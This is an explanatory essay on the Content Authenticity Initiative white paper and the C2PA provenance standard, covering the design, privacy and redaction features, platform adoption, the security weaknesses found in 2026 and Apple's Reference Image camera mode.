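A record can leave out steps and still pass the same tests as a full one, but viewers can't tell whether the missing steps hide a trade secret or a deception. This hardly matters for an illustration. A newspaper photo editor could reject a picture with such a record, but readers who see it on social media would have to notice the gap themselves.

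Rosenthol and colleagues wanted platforms to show a little information first and let people click for more. In their example, an icon opens a preview with thumbnails, the author, the date and a link to a website with the rest of the public record. The top level should generally cover who modified the file, when and how. They probably expected too many people to click, since few did in a later experiment by Forstner, Lysova and colleagues.

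### The first implementations

The Photoshop and Behance preview, announced on 20 October 2020, was the first public test of the design. Adobe built it on "an early version of the open standard". According to The Columbian's *Adobe unveils authentication tool in battle against deepfakes*, the company planned a general release for 2021. The preview did not cover cameras, where a file's history begins.

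Qualcomm, which designs smartphone chips, and Truepic helped fill this gap. At an online event on 8 December 2020, the Content Authenticity Initiative presented the first photos to pass through the whole system, from capture through editing in Photoshop to publication. A prototype phone with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 chip attached the record in a "secure mode" when it took each picture. The photojournalist Sara Naomi Lewkowicz took the first one in New York on 15 November, according to PetaPixel's *Fixing Our Trust in Content*.

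Viewers could open a web page with thumbnails of earlier versions and the phone's signature. The demonstration showed that products from three companies could build one history, a good result four months after the white paper. But the consortium that was supposed to vet such signatures did not exist yet, so the demonstration gave strangers no independent reason to trust the phone's key.

### What C2PA kept and replaced

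C2PA wrote its draft standard in only eight months. Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) calls the white paper "foundational", and the technical documents support this. C2PA's first specification keeps the white paper's assertions, signed claims, redaction and JUMBF boxes, as well as its optional cloud storage and its rule against judging whether a history is good or bad. Several sentences in the specification's introduction are almost identical to the white paper's.

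Most of C2PA's changes are in the engineering. It replaced JSON with CBOR, a more compact binary format, for most assertions, and CMS with COSE, a signature format designed for CBOR. It also introduced the word "manifest" for a package containing the assertions, one claim and its signature. The newest package is called the "active manifest".

C2PA also moved the asset hash out of the claim and into a separate assertion, which made it easier to use different hashing methods for different files. For a long video, a program can hash each section separately, so a player can check one section without downloading the rest. The rules also require the hash to cover a video's timing data, because otherwise someone could slow down a signed video, as in the Pelosi case, and it would still pass the check.

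C2PA also dropped the white paper's direct reference to the previous claim. Instead, it treats the earlier version of an edited file as an ingredient labeled as the parent, so it records the history of a cropped photo and a magazine cover in the same way. If someone adds information without changing the picture, the program can write a shorter "update manifest" with no new asset hash.

C2PA kept the white paper's idea of a growing history. Its guidance for developers instructs programs to add a new manifest to those already in the file, much as the white paper had them add a new claim. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published on 5 January 2026, still preserves a file's existing history and adds each new change to it.

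## Trust, privacy and the limits of the design

The checks on the flooded-street photo prove that a particular key signed each record, but not that the key's owner is trustworthy. Rosenthol and colleagues therefore planned a trust list, similar to those web browsers keep, of the certificates or certificate issuers whose signatures the system would accept. The CAI's members would draw up the list, but the white paper left open who would run it.

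### Who signs, and who can stay anonymous

Tools and organisations usually hold the signing keys, so a reader can confirm that a picture came through the BBC's systems without learning who took it. A company's certificate is tied to its web domain, so a checking program can also compare the domain with the rest of the record. A record that credits Photoshop but has a signature from "badsoftware.com" would look suspicious.

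A photographer who wants to be identified with a picture can add an identity assertion, using a pseudonym or an existing identifier such as a researcher's ORCID number. Rosenthol and colleagues meant this option for cases where the certificate holder could reliably establish who the person was, so the reliability of a name in the record depends on how well the company that signed it checked the person's identity.

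C2PA later moved creator identity out of its core standard. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now handles it under its own trust model. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* covers that model separately from C2PA's trust lists. The split suits people who need anonymity, since a program can follow the core standard without handling names. It is less convenient for the artists Belsky promised credit, because crediting them now depends on a second set of rules.

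Rosenthol and colleagues insisted that valid data "does not imply anything about the trustworthiness of the content", whoever signs it. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene like any other. An icon on a picture should mean only that a record is present and has passed the checks.

The facts in a record can be wrong too. *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes a photo from a Leica M11-P, a camera that signs its pictures, whose record gives the wrong date because the photographer had not set the clock. The signature protects that date just as it would protect a correct one. Rosenthol and colleagues had foreseen this problem, and wanted viewers to be able to distinguish details the camera determines itself, such as the lens, from those that depend on a clock or GPS.

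### Redaction and the human rights workflow

Some information is dangerous to publish, so the design allows it to be removed from a file's record. If a newspaper receives a video whose record names the person who filmed it, its software can remove that assertion and note in the new claim that an identity was removed. Readers and programs can then decide whether to accept the removal. They might accept a missing name but not a missing list of edits.

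Redaction removes information only from the CAI record, so a location that also appears in the file's ordinary metadata stays until someone deletes it there too. Redaction also can't recall copies that are already public. A cloud provider can delete an assertion from its own servers, but other companies may have kept copies.

The white paper applies these tools to people who film human rights abuses. Some use a special app such as ProofMode, but most use their phone's camera app. If they are offline, the app writes the record into the file. They then send the video to an organisation they know or post it on a service such as WhatsApp or Twitter, where a newsroom or a human rights group may find it. The organisation reads the record, tries to contact the source, and may blur faces before publishing. Rosenthol and colleagues hoped that viewers who distrusted the publisher could then trust the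 source directly.

The workflow depends heavily on messaging apps and social networks preserving the record. The white paper also uses the term "redaction" inconsistently, applying it to blurring although its own definition covers only assertions. Blurring a face changes the picture, so the editor's program has to make a new claim. The editor must also redact any earlier thumbnail, or the record will still show the face.

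### What WITNESS welcomed and what worried it

The human rights group WITNESS published an assessment when the paper came out. It was pleased that the design did not require anyone to attach an identity, and that people could remove compromising details and keep the rest. It also approved of the decision not to certify whether content was true. Activists often face accusations that their genuine footage is fake, and WITNESS thought provenance records could help them respond.

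WITNESS's main worry about the trust list was that nobody had settled who would govern it. It wanted the list to have room for open-source and non-commercial projects from around the world, since a list that admitted only large companies could shut out the small apps that activists use. It also pointed out that there was still no way to audit CAI-compliant tools independently. It feared that governments already cracking down on "fake news" would use the system to suppress speech or increase surveillance. These criticisms deserve some weight because WITNESS had helped write the paper and so had reason to favor it.

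C2PA has since dealt with part of this through a conformance program, launched in 2025, which certifies products and certificate issuers and maintains an official trust list. But independent auditing is still weak. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code. C2PA's own harms assessment, *Due Diligence Actions*, recommends compliance mechanisms and lobbying for laws that avoid misuse.

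Ordinary software settings may also threaten privacy. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a newer WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously, but the file could reveal who she is.

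The filmmaker is hypothetical, but the white paper had tried to prevent this situation. Rosenthol and colleagues wanted creators to choose deliberately what to record, rather than have programs publish claims automatically. The current standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, "strongly" encourages developers to give creators control over some of the data but does not require it.

### Stripped records and photographed screens

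Rosenthol and colleagues admit that their design does not stop someone from deleting a file's whole record and adding a new one that names them as the originator. It also does not stop someone from photographing a print or a screen. The camera then signs the new photo, even if the picture it shows is fake. Engineers call this weakness the "analog hole".

The white paper suggests several partial remedies:

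- A watermark, a visible or hidden mark in the picture itself, can point to the record and help a program recover it after someone has deleted it.
- A camera can measure depth, which would help to distinguish a real street from a flat picture of one.
- Similarity search can find earlier or nearly identical copies of a picture.
- Independent time stamps can show which of two conflicting records is older, and the older one is more likely to be honest.

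The paper says these techniques support human judgment and are "not technological guarantees". People can remove watermarks, many cameras don't measure depth, and a search finds only indexed pictures. Time stamps help only if the real creator signed first and the person checking has both copies.

Robertson had worried in 2019 that tags would be either easy to strip off or as restrictive as copy protection. The white paper lets people copy, crop and edit a file or delete its record, but the signatures reveal changes to any record left in place. The design therefore avoids the drawbacks of copy protection, but it cannot prevent tampering.

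### What platforms keep and show

Social networks have mostly not preserved records, though the white paper expected them to. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "most upload paths" strip the credentials.

When Microsoft tested five platforms, only LinkedIn displayed the image's credentials automatically. The test did not establish whether the other four had deleted the credentials or hidden them. Either way, their viewers got a label that depended on the uploader's honesty.

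Tools outside the platforms can't do much about this. PetaPixel spent two weeks with a browser extension that displays credentials and found it "mostly useless". Its June 2025 article, *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, blamed the way the standard was rolled out.

In its older guidance for developers, C2PA noted that many publishers were also stripping image metadata and named The New York Times as one of them, with a link to a 2019 survey of news sites. The Times, a founder of the CAI, was apparently removing metadata from its own pictures at about the time it promised to help standardise such data.

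A California law may force platforms to do what the white paper expected of them. From January 2027, it will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that the wording could also cover unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Platforms would then pass on false dates and locations along with the signed records.

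### The security studies of 2026

Even a record that survives may not be reliable. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues, who come from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor, published a security analysis of C2PA. They identified two promises in the specifications. A checking program should detect tampering with the record, and it should detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They added three goals that they considered essential for any such system:

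- The signing device and the checking program should agree on the time stamp.
- Programs that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict.
- Checking programs should detect a change to any part of the file.

They concluded that C2PA achieved none of the five. Their clearest example is the Nikon Z6 III. After a photographer showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked its certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid. Another certified tool reported it as invalid, and neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

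The white paper provided for certificate revocation, but C2PA made checking for it optional out of concern for privacy. The only check it permits is asking an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what a viewer is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids it.

They also found that someone can replace a record's time stamp undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. This weakens the white paper's idea of using time stamps to tell an original from a re-signed copy.

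Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photo's location in a part of the file that the hash did not cover, so that people could remove it later. Researchers changed the location, and a certified tool displayed the false location. Under the white paper's method, the location would have been an assertion, so the change would have shown up.

Old provenance records can also fail verification. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

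Most of these faults lie in C2PA's later rules and in particular products, not in the basic idea of signed claims. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising and say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporate some of their suggestions. But they found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns, and they advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence, financial disclosures or journalism, which was the white paper's first example.

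C2PA has apparently not published a reply. In its closest statement, the older *Content Credentials Explained*, C2PA (2025) said that the technology "is not a cure-all for misinformation" and should complement fact-checking and forensics. That is a fair answer to people who oversell the standard, but it does not explain why a revoked certificate should pass.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI-generated images a hidden watermark that marked them as synthetic and a valid C2PA record that described only ordinary editing. Each signal passed its own check, although the two contradicted each other. The record complied with C2PA's rules, which do not require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

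When Nemecek and colleagues checked the watermark and the C2PA record together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly. A real platform would probably do worse, since the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew what to look for. They also signed the records with their own certificate, which a program that enforced C2PA's trust list would reject. Still, comparing the two signals looks like an easy improvement.

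Microsoft's researchers, including the white paper's co-author Paul England, viewed C2PA more favourably in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in the standard, but the researchers still concluded that no method is foolproof. They considered what might happen if a company signed a file, added a hidden watermark and stored a fingerprint of it (a rough hash that still matches after small changes). Of the 60 possible combinations of results, 20 justified high confidence.

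In 16 of those 20, the file still contained a record that matched it exactly. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored copy of the record with a matching hash. A watermark can therefore make up for a deleted record, as hoped in the white paper, but only if the picture itself has not changed. If a social network compresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the record, but the hash will no longer match. The researchers advise against showing such uncertain results to the public.

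The researchers also doubted records that people sign on their own computers, because the owner can alter the signing program. Phones are easier to secure, and cameras need protected chips. This is awkward for the human rights workflow, which lets people work offline. The researchers accepted that activists can't always reach a secure online service, and wanted better-protected devices to be widely available.

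An accurate record can also mislead. If someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photo, a label that correctly reports the use of AI may make viewers think the whole picture is fake. The New York Times had a similar worry about Photoshop 2027. Researchers suggest showing viewers the original and where the edit was made, which requires platforms to keep the detailed record.

### Apple's different answer

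In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In *Apple Reference Image: A New Approach for Verified Photography* (2026), the company argues that C2PA-based systems attach provenance data after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed, and that they can tie a picture to a particular device or person.

In Apple's system, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them, which produces a "digital negative". The phone adds two time stamps from Apple's servers, one obtained before the photo and one after, and Apple guarantees that the photo was taken between them. The phone fetches a new stamp every 15 minutes on average.

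If the photographer wants a viewable reference image, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service designed so that even Apple can't see the data. The service checks the signatures, does the minimum processing and adds Apple's signature. The photographer can edit the normal photo freely, and the reference image still shows what the sensor captured.

Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. Apple, however, says outsiders can't link two images to one device. Apple can also revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, according to an Apple post quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026).

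The system described in the white paper relied on a list of trusted companies and recorded a picture's edits. Apple's approach requires viewers to trust only one company and certifies a single moment in a picture's history. This leaves fewer places for something to go wrong, but it doesn't help illustrators and tells viewers much less about how a newspaper prepared a photo.

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who also co-wrote the white paper, had argued for such a camera mode for more than a decade. Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) called the feature the most reliable capture method so far for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He also praised Apple for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity and for planning how to respond if the system fails.

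Gregory was less sure about photographed screens. Apple uses a private AI model to check for sensor data that its cameras should not produce, but he noted that Apple had not said whether the model checks for pictures of other pictures. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem and also questioned how far the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

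Access is also limited, since the mode works only on Apple's newest and most expensive phones. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) also reports launch restrictions in China and the European Union. WITNESS warned in 2020 that requiring a particular device could exclude vulnerable people, and many of the activists in the white paper's workflow are unlikely to own an iPhone 18 Pro.
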